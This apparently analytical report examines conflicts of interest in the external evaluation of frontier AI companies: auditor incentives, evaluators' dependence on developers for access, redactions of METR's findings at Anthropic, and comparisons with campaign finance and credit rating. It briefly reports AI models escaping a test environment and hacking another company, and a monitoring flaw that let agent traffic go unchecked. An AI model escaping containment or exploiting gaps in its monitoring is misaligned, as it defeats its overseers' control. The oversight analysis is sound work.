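On 29 September 2026 executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised to set up strong internal controls, hire an "independent external auditor" to assess whether the controls work, and create a board committee to review the findings. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

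The companies later agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies have until the end of January to adopt minimum internal standards for their controls, so some auditors may start work before there are standards to check against.

Each company chooses its own auditor. Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord does not define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could therefore have its controls assessed by the firm that designed them. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but the accord does leave these points undefined. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns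 that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people.

Kalkar and colleagues see the accord as a return to the issuer-pays model. They argue that evaluators who compete for a developer's repeat business have a reason to be lenient, as rating agencies did. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) makes a similar case and proposes a federal clearinghouse to assign auditors to companies. The comparison is right about the central problem, which is that the company under review picks the reviewer and can pick another next year. Nothing in the accord stops it from shopping for a favourable view.

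In the model by Bolton and colleagues, a credit rating agency earned its fee only if it gave a good rating. An AI evaluator normally gets paid whatever it finds, so its incentive to soften a report comes from the prospect of another contract. Suppose a renewal is worth $2 million in profit, and softening a report raises the chance of renewal from 60% to 90%, for an expected gain of $600,000. If there is a 10% chance that outsiders will discover what the evaluator played down, softening the report pays unless discovery would cost it more than $6 million. A large consultancy might lose far more than that, but a small evaluator might not have $6 million of future business to lose.

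AI testing also has fewer buyers than the credit rating market, so comparing the two understates how much an evaluator could depend on each client. The accord has six signatories, while a dozen arrangers were behind most of the subprime deals in the SEC's sample. An evaluator that earned equal fees from all six signatories and had no other customers would get about 17% of its income from each, which is above the SEC's 10% limit for US rating agencies.

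Reputation may work better in AI than it did in credit ratings, at least for now. Because regulations relied on credit ratings before 2008, a AAA rating was useful even to a buyer who doubted it. A developer can release an AI model in the United States without any private evaluator's approval, so an evaluation is worth paying for mainly if outsiders believe it. That gives developers a reason to hire an evaluator with a good name. The accord weakens that reason, because a company can keep its promise by hiring any auditor. Laws that require audits could weaken it further if they don't control who does the audits. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028.

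Outsiders can also catch some mistakes faster than bond investors could. If an evaluator wrongly reports that a model is poor at hacking, other researchers may find out within days of the release. They can't check a report about a company's internal controls, or about a model that only its staff can use, in the same way. Concern for their reputation therefore gives evaluators less reason to be accurate in the audits that the accord calls for than in ordinary tests of public models.

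### If developers did not pay

The best defence of company funding is that nobody else is offering enough money. CAISSI's yearly budget is one-twentieth of what Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest in an average year. Donors support METR, but not enough for it to hire everyone it wants. If developers stopped paying, there would probably be less testing.

There is also a case for making companies pay on principle. Kalkar and colleagues argue that frontier companies, not taxpayers, should bear the cost because they create the risks, profit from the products and know most about the dangers. This is persuasive, but it doesn't justify letting companies choose who receives the money. A pooled fund could charge them without giving them that choice. No such fund exists yet for frontier AI, so evaluators have to choose between a developer's fee and a donor's grant.

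Most safeguards that funders and recipients describe concern the evaluation itself. The AI Evaluator Forum wants evaluators to keep full editorial control and refuse any payment that depends on their findings, and Common Sense Media promises that funders have no say. These rules would stop a funder from dictating a result, but not from quietly giving its money to someone else the following year because it disliked an honest report. The Forum therefore also asks for funding mechanisms that give evaluators confidence that they will still have money after an unflattering report. This is probably the most valuable of its financial conditions, and it is the hardest for a single company to offer credibly.

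### No measurement yet

No published study has measured whether the source of funding changes the results of AI evaluations. The case against company-paid testing rests on incentives and on evidence from other fields, mainly credit rating and medicine.

A study like the Cochrane review would need many evaluations of similar models by paid and unpaid testers, and the field has produced relatively few. Evaluators also test for different abilities, so one report may be milder than another because it covers a less dangerous ability. Even METR would be an imperfect comparison, because it uses free tokens from the companies it evaluates.

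Anthropic may have created a small natural experiment by bringing in both METR, which takes no fee, and Accenture, which does. If both assessed the same model for the same risks and published their findings, outsiders could see whether the paid evaluator was consistently more lenient. Two evaluators at one company would not be enough to establish whether payment makes evaluators more lenient, but researchers could start collecting the reports now.

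## What campaign contributions buy

Nobody has measured whether funding changes the results of AI evaluations, but political scientists have spent decades measuring what campaign money does in the US Congress. Campaign finance is also the main example in the theory of institutional corruption. Candidates have to reach voters as part of their job, they need money to do it, and giving them money is legal. An individual may currently give a federal candidate up to $3,500 for the primary and another $3,500 for the general election. Thompson doubts that any realistic public funding system would free candidates from fund-raising altogether, because politicians also raise money to win organisational support and leadership positions.

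Investigators look into a scandal such as the Keating Five only after something has gone badly wrong, so the case can show that one donor got special help but not whether ordinary donors get more attention than other people.

### An experiment on 191 congressional offices

In the summer of 2013, CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group, wanted members of the House of Representatives to support a bill banning a chemical. Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, built a randomised experiment into the group's requests for meetings.

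The sample was all 191 representatives of one party who had not already cosponsored the bill. In each district, about a dozen CREDO members who lived there and had given to political campaigns agreed to attend a meeting. Kalla and Broockman sorted the offices into groups of three with similar ideology, seniority and environmental voting records, and picked one office from each group at random. That office received an email asking for a meeting with "local campaign donors". The other two received almost the same email, but it called the visitors "local constituents".

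The email asked for half an hour with the representative or, failing that, a senior aide. It didn't say which campaigns the donors had supported, and it offered nothing in return. CREDO's staff used a fixed script to answer any questions so that they wouldn't treat the two groups differently.

| Most senior person the office provided | 127 offices told "constituents" | 64 offices told "donors" |
|---|---|---|
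| The representative | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| The representative or the chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Any senior official, including the legislative director or deputy chief of staff | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% |

Offices that knew they were dealing with donors made the representative or chief of staff available about five times as often as other offices did, and any senior official more than three times as often. If knowing this made no difference, gaps this large would appear by chance less than 1% of the time. The result for representatives alone is less certain. Donors were only slightly more likely to get a meeting of some kind, so they mainly gained access to more senior people.

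The percentages represent only eight of 64 offices (12.5%) and three of 127 (2.4%). The evidence that donors got better access is therefore much stronger than the estimate of how much better it was.

Kalla and Broockman could not tell why the offices preferred donors. A representative might hope for a donation or want to keep the donors from funding an opponent. Staff might also assume that donors know more about policy, or that a group mentioning donations cares more about its bill. All of these reasons put people who can't afford to donate at a disadvantage, even the ones that don't involve wanting money.

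Donors may not have the same advantage everywhere. Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez sent freedom of information requests to municipalities in five states and found no evidence that officials treated donors better (*Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*). This may be because officials must by law answer such requests, whereas a chief of staff can turn down a meeting.

### Votes and policy

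Studies of what legislators do after the meetings have mostly found much smaller effects. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2002) surveyed nearly 40 articles on votes in Congress and donations from political action committees (PACs), through which companies, unions and other groups give to candidates. In about three out of four tests, the donations either had no statistically significant effect or seemed to reduce support for the donor's side.

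Ansolabehere and colleagues also ran their own analysis, using scores that the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, gave representatives between 1978 and 1994. The scores run from 0 to 100 and measure how often a representative voted the Chamber's way. In the simplest comparison, an extra $60,000 from corporate PACs was associated with a change of at most 2 points, while a change in the representative's party was associated with a change of more than 30. When they instead compared each representative's scores across years, the effect of donations disappeared.

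Their other argument starts from a question the economist Gordon Tullock asked in 1972: if donations buy policy, why do companies give so little? One estimate implied that sugar producers had given $192,000 in 1985 and kept subsidies worth more than $5 billion over five years. If donations brought such returns, every large company should have given as much as it could. Yet in 2000 only 60% of the 500 largest American companies had a PAC, and only 4% of PAC donations came near the legal limit of $10,000. Most of the money came from individuals, who gave $115 on average. Ansolabehere and colleagues conclude that most people give to campaigns as they give to charity, because they care about the cause.

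Later work on policy has produced similar findings. According to a Cato Institute research brief based on a study by Fowler, Garro and Spenkuch, companies do not on average benefit when a candidate they funded wins. In a 2022 study of the insurance industry, Fouirnaies and Fowler also found little evidence that donations bought favourable policies.

An average can hide exceptions, though. Wen, in *Political Donations and Rent-Seeking*, found that in states that already had more corruption, health insurers that gave more to state officials received more income from the public programmes Medicare and Medicaid. Wen sees this as evidence of potential "pay-to-play", which would be closer to bribery than to institutional corruption.

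### How donors can gain attention without changing votes

Most donors give to politicians who already agree with them, so they rarely need to change a politician's mind. They may want a friendly legislator to spend time on their issue rather than another one. *Campaign Contributions and Access to Congressional Offices*, an article on foreign lobbying, points out that access lets groups influence the drafting of a bill and the changes a committee makes to it. If a donor gets a helpful clause into a bill that was going to pass anyway, every legislator may vote the same way they would have without the clause, and a study of votes will find no effect.

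Researchers who study votes also have trouble separating the effect of money from the donors' choice of whom to fund. Suppose donors give only to wavering legislators, and their money raises the share who vote yes from 40% to 60%. Firm allies, who get nothing, vote yes 90% of the time. A researcher who compared the two groups would find that funded legislators were 30 points less likely to vote yes, even though the money had made them 20 points more likely to do so.

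Studies can just as easily overstate the effect of contributions. If donors give only to firm allies, who vote yes 90% of the time, and everyone else votes yes 30% of the time, money will seem to raise support by 60 points even if it has no effect. Comparing the same legislator over time, as Ansolabehere and colleagues did, removes much of this bias. It doesn't fully remove the risk of understating the effect, because donors can still give more in years when they expect a legislator to waver.

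Comparing legislators who received a company's money with those who did not can also miss some of the money's influence, because a legislator who has never received a donation from the company may still give it a hearing in the hope of getting one. Kalla and Broockman say that looking only at the money spent is like police counting guns as important in robberies only when someone fires one.

None of this shows that donors get the policies they want, since a chief of staff can meet with them and then do nothing. CREDO's campaign can't settle the question, because the House never voted on the bill and only nine representatives cosponsored it during the study, the same share in each group. The experiment measured a distortion in how officials spend their time, but whether this distorts the laws they write is still mostly a matter of inference.

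### Whether access is corruption in law

The US Supreme Court takes a much narrower view of corruption than Thompson or Lessig. In *Citizens United* (2010) it held that corporations have a right to spend unlimited amounts on elections and said that access is not corruption. A year later it struck down an Arizona scheme that gave public money to candidates with less funding, as OPB's *Supreme Court strikes down limits on political party spending* (2026) recounts. That ruling made it harder to fund campaigns by other means. In *McCutcheon* (2014) the Court removed the cap on the total one person could give to federal candidates and parties.

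In the latest decision, *National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (30 June 2026), the U.S. Supreme Court voted six to three to strike down limits on what a political party may spend in coordination with its own candidates. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that Congress may restrict campaign money only to prevent quid pro quo corruption, meaning "a direct exchange of an official act for money", or the appearance of it. Congress may not restrict it to reduce donors' influence or access. The Court reasoned that voters support candidates who share their interests, and that democracy requires politicians to respond to those supporters.

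Justice Elena Kagan argued in her dissent that removing the limits would make direct exchanges easier. She did not defend them as a way to make access more equal. A donor can write one cheque for $551,300 to a joint fund-raising committee, made up of $7,000 for the candidate, $44,300 for the national party and $10,000 for each of 50 state parties. The state parties usually pass their shares to the national party, which can now use the money to pay the candidate's bills. The majority replied that limits on direct donations, disclosure rules and the rules against steering a party donation to a particular candidate were enough protection.

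The Court was deciding when the government may restrict political speech, whereas Thompson asks whether a practice tends to undermine an institution's procedures. A constitutional right can protect a practice that undermines them. The Court is right that politicians should listen to the people who elect them, but this doesn't explain the CREDO result very well. Every office heard from people who lived in the district and supported the same bill, but the offices treated them differently depending on whether the email mentioned donations.

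The argument from democracy is even weaker for an oversight body. Representatives are supposed to be responsive to their supporters, but a safety evaluator has no such duty to the company whose model it is testing.

### From a need to a narrower view

Campaign finance illustrates a mechanism that can work in other institutions, without anyone making a deal:

1. **A need.** Officials need something to do their work, such as money for a campaign.
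2. **A supplier.** Somebody outside the institution can provide it, and can also stop providing it.
3. **Preferential attention.** Officials make time for the supplier, or for people who might become suppliers, more readily than for others.
4. **A narrower view.** Because their time is limited, officials hear more about the supplier's concerns and less about everyone else's, and they come to understand the problem in the supplier's terms.

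The CREDO figures illustrate how the third step could lead to the fourth. If congressional offices received 100 requests from groups of donors and 500 from groups of other constituents, and granted meetings with the representative or chief of staff at the rates in the experiment, each set of groups would get about 12 meetings. Donors would have made a sixth of the requests and received half of the meetings, although no official had promised them anything.

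The fourth step has less evidence than the third. Kalla and Broockman cite research by Kristina Miler suggesting that access brings a group's concerns to the top of legislators' minds, and they note that people who can afford to donate have markedly different priorities from the wider public. But an official who knows this can correct for it by seeking out people who haven't asked for a meeting.

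The supplier's leverage also depends on how easily officials can get what they need from someone else. Ansolabehere and colleagues think that interest groups have little influence over votes in Congress partly because politicians can raise enough money from individuals, about 21 million of whom gave in 2000. An AI evaluator that wants to test an unreleased model can get it only from the company that built it, so the weak effect of contributions on votes is poor evidence that evaluators can resist the same pressure.

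## Access to AI models as a favour that companies can withdraw

In the CREDO experiment, donors got better access to officials. In AI testing, the overseers need access to models, and the companies they test decide whether to grant it, how much of a model to show, how long the access lasts, and what the overseers may publish.

### How much an evaluator can see

Outside testers have mostly worked through an interface that lets them send prompts to a model and read its replies. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, argue that such testing misses risks that depend on how a company uses and supervises its own models. Developers can offer much more access than this, and each kind lets testers answer different questions.

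| What the developer provides | What an evaluator can learn | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The public interface | How the product treats an ordinary user | What the model could do if its safeguards failed |
| A version without safeguards | Whether the model is capable of something dangerous | Why it behaves as it does |
| The model's written reasoning | Whether it considered deceiving someone, or suspected a test | Anything that influenced the answer but that the model did not write down |
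| Weights and other internals | How the model arrives at answers, and how it changes with more training | How the company uses and monitors it |
| Internal systems, documents and staff | Whether the company's own safeguards work in practice | Whatever the company puts outside the agreed scope |

Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, can run the model without the developer's permission and train its safeguards away, so developers have a good reason to guard the weights. Charnock and colleagues point out that remote testing carries a similar danger, because an attacker who broke into an evaluator's network might steal its access to the model. They therefore favour embedded assessments, in which evaluators work inside the company, on its equipment.

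METR carried out the first one in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to get past the systems that monitor the company's internal AI agents. The flaws included a single setting that, if changed, caused the monitoring software to misclassify the agents' traffic and probably leave it unchecked. METR called this "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Testing the model through a public interface would not have revealed the flaw, because it was in the software around the model.

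Investigators may still lack access when they work on site at a company. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators could not send prompts to the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

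### Terms that come with access

Evaluators usually sign a confidentiality agreement. Some secrecy is necessary, because publicly describing a weakness in a company's monitoring could help someone exploit it before the company fixes it. After the March exercise, METR (2026) gave Anthropic a 26-page report and showed a redacted version to only some of its own staff. It published more detailed findings in May.

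Developers also worry about lawsuits. A US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach, and an evaluator's notes could end up in court in the same way. To reassure developers, Charnock and colleagues suggest that contracts could include an exit clause, letting a company withdraw before the evaluator publishes anything. This seems a bad idea, because a company could use the clause to keep an unfavourable report private, and readers would see only the assessments that had gone well.

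The length of the visit limits which questions an evaluator can ask. Six days may be enough to reconstruct a single incident, but not to find out whether a company's monitoring works from month to month. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment with detailed public reports at least every quarter. They also want evaluators to have the same access as employees doing similar work, and to get a reason whenever the company refuses a request. An evaluator can't always tell whether a missing document matters, but it can at least report publicly that the company refused to provide it.

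The company normally reads the report before publication, but its rights over the text vary. It may be allowed only to correct factual errors, to remove certain kinds of information, to remove anything that is not already public, or to stop publication. METR has worked under several of these arrangements at Anthropic in a single year.

Government institutes set the terms of their access to models in memoranda and similar agreements. NIST announced in August 2024 that the American institute had signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to receive access to major new models before and after their release. The British government signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI in July 2025 that is voluntary and not legally binding. With such agreements, the two sides do not have to negotiate every test from scratch, but the institute gains no right to access that it could enforce in court.

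### How a report gets softer

The desire to be invited back can influence even an evaluator that cares only about safety. Suppose an evaluator usually finds four serious flaws on each visit, and the developer fixes them. It has just finished a report and thinks frank wording would reduce its chance of another visit from 90% to 70%. Frank wording would then reduce the expected number of flaws fixed by 0.2 × 4, or 0.8. Unless the evaluator expects the frank wording itself to do more good than that, it will choose the milder version, and it can defend that choice on safety grounds.

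The temptation to soften a report to keep access is harder to resist than a fee, because giving in does not feel selfish. It also rests on a guess about how the developer would react. An evaluator that always softens its reports never finds out whether the developer would have tolerated a harsh one, so a mistaken fear of losing access can last for years.

An evaluator that depends on a company for access might do more than soften its wording. It might propose a test of hacking ability, which the company would welcome, rather than an examination of how managers respond to safety warnings. It might also deliver its worst findings privately and leave them out of the public report. Withholding findings is sometimes responsible, as when the company has yet to fix a security hole, so an outsider would struggle to tell whether the evaluator was being responsible or timid.

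Developers can also end up with milder evaluators even if no evaluator softens a report. A developer might start with five blunt evaluators and five mild ones, and each year invite back 90% of the mild ones but only 60% of the blunt ones. After three years it would have, on average, 3.6 mild evaluators and 1.1 blunt ones, so the mild share would have risen from half to more than three-quarters. The developer might sincerely believe that it had kept the people who were easiest to work with.

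Developers' control over access is a structural risk. Nobody has yet compared enough drafts, published reports and later invitations to measure how much that control changes what evaluators write.

### Seventeen days without new models

On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. According to Kelly (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. Two days before the Politico story, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

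A senior US official told Politico that the companies were American and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". A government may reasonably want to be the first to examine a product that could threaten its security. But UK AISI had been testing models before release, and starting late can defeat the purpose of doing so. If an institute had three weeks, a 17-day wait would leave it four days for testing.

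The companies did not object to Washington's request, according to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), a Russian report that draws partly on Politico. The report also says that Anthropic restricted the institute's access to another new model, Claude Mythos 5.1, after the request. By Kelly's count, Anthropic had declined to submit a model twice within a month. A British law requiring access would have forced the companies to choose between two governments, but there was no such law, so they could do as Washington asked without legal consequences.

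The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, calls the change a sign of a softer American stance on international safety work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute can no longer count on privileged access, and they advise it to develop work that does not depend on testing models before release.

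This case does not meet Thompson's three-part test. Early access is an institutional gain for UK AISI, but there is no sign that the developers received anything from the institute in return, or that they withheld models because of something it had found. The suspension is better evidence of dependence in Lessig's sense. British ministers chose to rely on developers' consent, but they are much less likely to have meant their institute to rely on the White House's consent.

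The suspension may have a lasting effect on the institute's behaviour. Its managers now know that access can stop within days, for reasons unrelated to the quality of their work. They could respond by depending less on early access, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest, or by taking more care not to annoy the people who grant it.

### METR inside Anthropic

In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, promised embedded access. When Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture that month, it said that embedded evaluators would be able to watch models during training, follow the decisions behind them, and talk directly to employees.

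On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving this kind of access to a team from METR. It was also working with SecureBio, a non-profit that assesses biological risks, and had begun talks with others, including Hugging Face. The six-person METR team has company equipment and office space, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic encouraged its employees to share information with the team as they would with colleagues.

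Anthropic also gave up the right to block METR's reports (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*). It may still demand redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, provided it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

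METR's next publications came from work begun earlier, on different terms. On 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had held the right to veto their review and redact any part of it. The company redacted nothing. The reviewers made minor changes in response to its comments but changed none of their conclusions.

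A larger study followed on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about 15 interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though they would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

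METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a statement about redactions. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, and it listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. The broad right to redact seems inconsistent with the narrow categories that Anthropic had announced three weeks earlier, though METR had started the study in August, which may explain the difference.

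Anthropic redacted less text from METR's work in October, when it held a veto, than in November, when it had the right to redact non-public information. The October reviewers had seen only an internal version of a report, while the November team had studied private data such as computing power and staff numbers. Evaluators with deeper access learn more that a company wants to keep secret, so better access can lead to a report that is harder for readers to check.

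Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, and people worried about the speed of AI development might share it. Removing such information also protects Anthropic's commercial position. Readers cannot tell how much each consideration mattered without seeing the evidence.

Cotra (2026) had warned about this problem in September, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Financial auditors can check a company's accounts against settled rules, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether an advanced AI system might escape human control. Cotra therefore wants the evidence to be public, so that safety standards do not rest on private judgement. METR's study supports this concern. Its staff wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations,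 and that both they and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to put it together. Because the evidence was redacted, outsiders could not interpret it for themselves.

METR's access revealed that an accurate public statement by Anthropic had sounded more certain than the company's private analysis justified. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private analysis was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also thought the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a figure of 1.97 and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

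In a separate review published the same day, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low. But METR thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR's arrangement fits the first part of Thompson's test, since access to the models is useful to METR only for its work. In return, Anthropic sees drafts before the public does, which counts as access, and can remove evidence, which is closer to an action. The link between what METR receives and what it gives Anthropic is weaker than it was for the imaginary evaluator Calder. Anthropic can still end the arrangement, so METR has a reason to please it, but under the October terms Anthropic cannot suppress a report and METR can complain publicly about a redaction. The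 redactions deprive readers of evidence, but they do not show that METR softened its conclusions, some of which were awkward for the company.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers with an unqualified no, partly because METR has no authority over Anthropic that the company could not revoke. This is correct, and it undermines Amodei's comparison with banking, because American bank examiners work inside banks under a federal law. But the paper underrates what an evaluator can do by publishing. Although METR cannot stop Anthropic from releasing a model, it did tell the public that a warning threshold had plausibly been crossed.

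EconoTimes also reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. Hardly anyone outside Anthropic can repeat a study based on private interviews and data, so a second evaluator inside the company may be the only realistic check on METR's work. Accenture could provide that check, but Anthropic gives it access and pays its fee.

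### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety (Associated Press, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

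Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement over safety. The company says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The public accounts do not show who is right. An employee can break a legitimate rule about sharing secrets with an outside evaluator while trying to help, but a company can also use such a rule as a pretext. Determining which happened here would require seeing the policy, the messages, and how OpenAI had treated other employees who did similar things.

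Thompson's test does not fit the dismissals well. METR gained nothing from them and gave OpenAI nothing in return. If OpenAI punished the researchers for helping an evaluator, it wronged them, but that did not corrupt METR. If the researchers did mishandle sensitive information, the dismissals were ordinary discipline.

The dismissals still matter for access, because contact with employees is one of the main things an embedded evaluator gains. Charnock and colleagues expect staff to tell on-site evaluators things in informal conversation that they would not put in writing, possibly including concerns they have not raised with their managers. They list this as a risk for developers, but it is a large part of the benefit for evaluators. Employees who are unsure which conversations could lose them their jobs will probably say less, whatever the truth about these three. An evaluator might then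 learn much less, even with the same passes and laptops as before.

### Access by right

Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model without the provider's invitation. It can do so if the documents it has demanded leave doubt about whether the provider is following the law, or to investigate systemic risks, which are risks serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. It may ask for access through an interface or other technical means, including source code, and it may appoint independent experts to do the testing.

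When it requests access, the Commission must give the provider its legal basis, its reasons and a deadline. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The next evaluation therefore does not depend on whether the company liked the last one. This breaks the link at issue in Thompson's test, because an overseer with a legal right to access does not receive it as a favour that it might feel obliged to return.

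A legal right of access has limits. The Commission can use Article 92 only in those two situations, so it cannot routinely examine every new model. The Act mainly covers models that a provider puts on the EU market, so the Commission has less power over a system that only the developer's employees use. The Commission also needs people who know what to ask for. A company could hand over exactly what the Commission requested without mentioning a monitoring flaw that an evaluator working on site would have heard about informally.

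The EU also relies partly on a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. Charnock and colleagues note that companies that sign it must have qualified independent evaluators test their models, but these evaluators are not official inspectors chosen without the company's involvement.

### What voluntary access has achieved

Critics of the voluntary system have to account for its results. UK AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, although no law required them to.

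Defenders of voluntary access can argue that evaluators would learn less if companies were forced to grant it. Companies that expect a fine may send every question to their lawyers and disclose only what the law specifically requires. An evaluator the company has invited may get candid answers, and developers have a selfish reason to give them, since they would rather learn about a flaw from METR than from a hacker. OpenAI said that the Hugging Face incident had cost it a great deal and delayed its research.

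But inspectors in other industries have both legal powers and deep access. Charnock and colleagues cite American rules for on-site inspection of nuclear plants, banks and meat producers. Voluntary schemes can also discourage openness because, as Charnock and colleagues point out, a developer that lets evaluators in risks embarrassment and lawsuits that it could avoid by refusing. The defence is therefore a better argument for keeping cooperation alongside a legal duty than for having no legal duty.

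METR's own record at Anthropic is the best evidence against the fear of retaliation. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of the company's February assessment of the risks from automated research. METR wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." It criticised the company's staff survey for its small sample, framing and imprecise questions, and thought the survey showed little about the overall level of risk. Three months later, METR began its eleven weeks inside Anthropic, with far more access than before.

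This shows that an evaluator can publish a harsh report and keep its access, though METR may be unusually safe. It is the best-known evaluator of its kind, and Amodei named it as an example when he made his public commitment, so withdrawing its access after a bad review would have embarrassed the company. A small firm with one client lacks this protection. There is also no public record of evaluators that developers decided not to invite back. Such an evaluator would have no new report to publish, and its confidentiality agreement might prevent it from explaining why.

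## Staff who move between overseers and AI companies

AI overseers depend on developers for experienced staff as well as for models. They recruit people who have worked at AI companies and lose staff to the same companies. Economists call this movement the revolving door and have studied it mainly in finance, patents and drug regulation.

A shared labour market can affect oversight in four ways:

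| Effect | How it arises | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Leniency towards a future employer | Staff go easy on a company they might like to join | Milder findings about that company |
| Assumptions from a past employer | Former company staff keep its view of which risks matter | Some questions never come up |
| Selection | The people who apply, get hired or leave differ from those who don't | A bias in either direction, although nobody changes their behaviour |
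| Showing skill | Staff do careful or strict work because employers notice it | More accurate or tougher findings |

These effects differ under Thompson's test. A job is a personal gain, so softening a report in the hope of getting one is closer to individual corruption than softening it to keep an institute's access. Shared assumptions are a purer case of institutional corruption, because the overseer gains expertise it needs and the company gets a more sympathetic hearing even if nobody wants that result.

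Occasionally, a company gives an official a job as a bribe. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* (Emery and Faccio, 2025) describes a senior US Air Force official who inflated the price of a deal to lease aircraft from Boeing, the official's future employer, then pleaded guilty to corruption and was sentenced to nine months in jail. But most research on the revolving door looks for patterns across many careers, which aren't enough to prove any individual guilty.

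### Analysts and examiners who favoured future employers

Credit analysts often leave a rating agency to work for a company they have rated. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving doors on Wall Street*, compared these analysts' ratings with those from other agencies, which should also have risen if a company's finances had improved. The departing analysts became more generous than the other agencies towards their future employers, but did not inflate their ratings of other companies.

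Ratings were inflated by an average of 0.18 to 0.23 notches, according to the University of Chicago's business school. A notch is one step on the rating scale, so this is like raising about one rating in five by one step.

Tabakovic and Wollmann found something similar at the US patent office. Their data covered more than 10,000 examiners and over a million applications from 2001 to 2015. About 1,000 of the examiners left to practise patent law, and they had granted 10% to 16% more patents to the companies that later hired them. Examiners were also more generous to companies near their old universities, where they might have wanted to live. Wollmann thinks examiners learn to keep their future careers in mind, even if no company promises them a job.

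That last result may have a gentler explanation. The Cornaggias and another colleague, Ryan Israelsen, found that analysts gave higher ratings to municipal bonds from the states where they grew up, and that analysts who had moved away were more lenient than those who still lived there. Kimberly Cornaggia attributes this to happy memories, which could also explain some of the examiners' generosity.

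Selection is harder to rule out. An analyst who thinks well of a company may want to work there, and the company may prefer to hire an admirer. Ben Lourie, who found that stock analysts also favoured their future employers, asked why a company would hire an analyst who wasn't bullish on it. The credit analysts began to favour their future employers in their last year on the job, which fits a response to job prospects better than a long-held opinion. Even so, their ratings can't show whether they knew they were being generous.

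### Regulators who were stricter before they left

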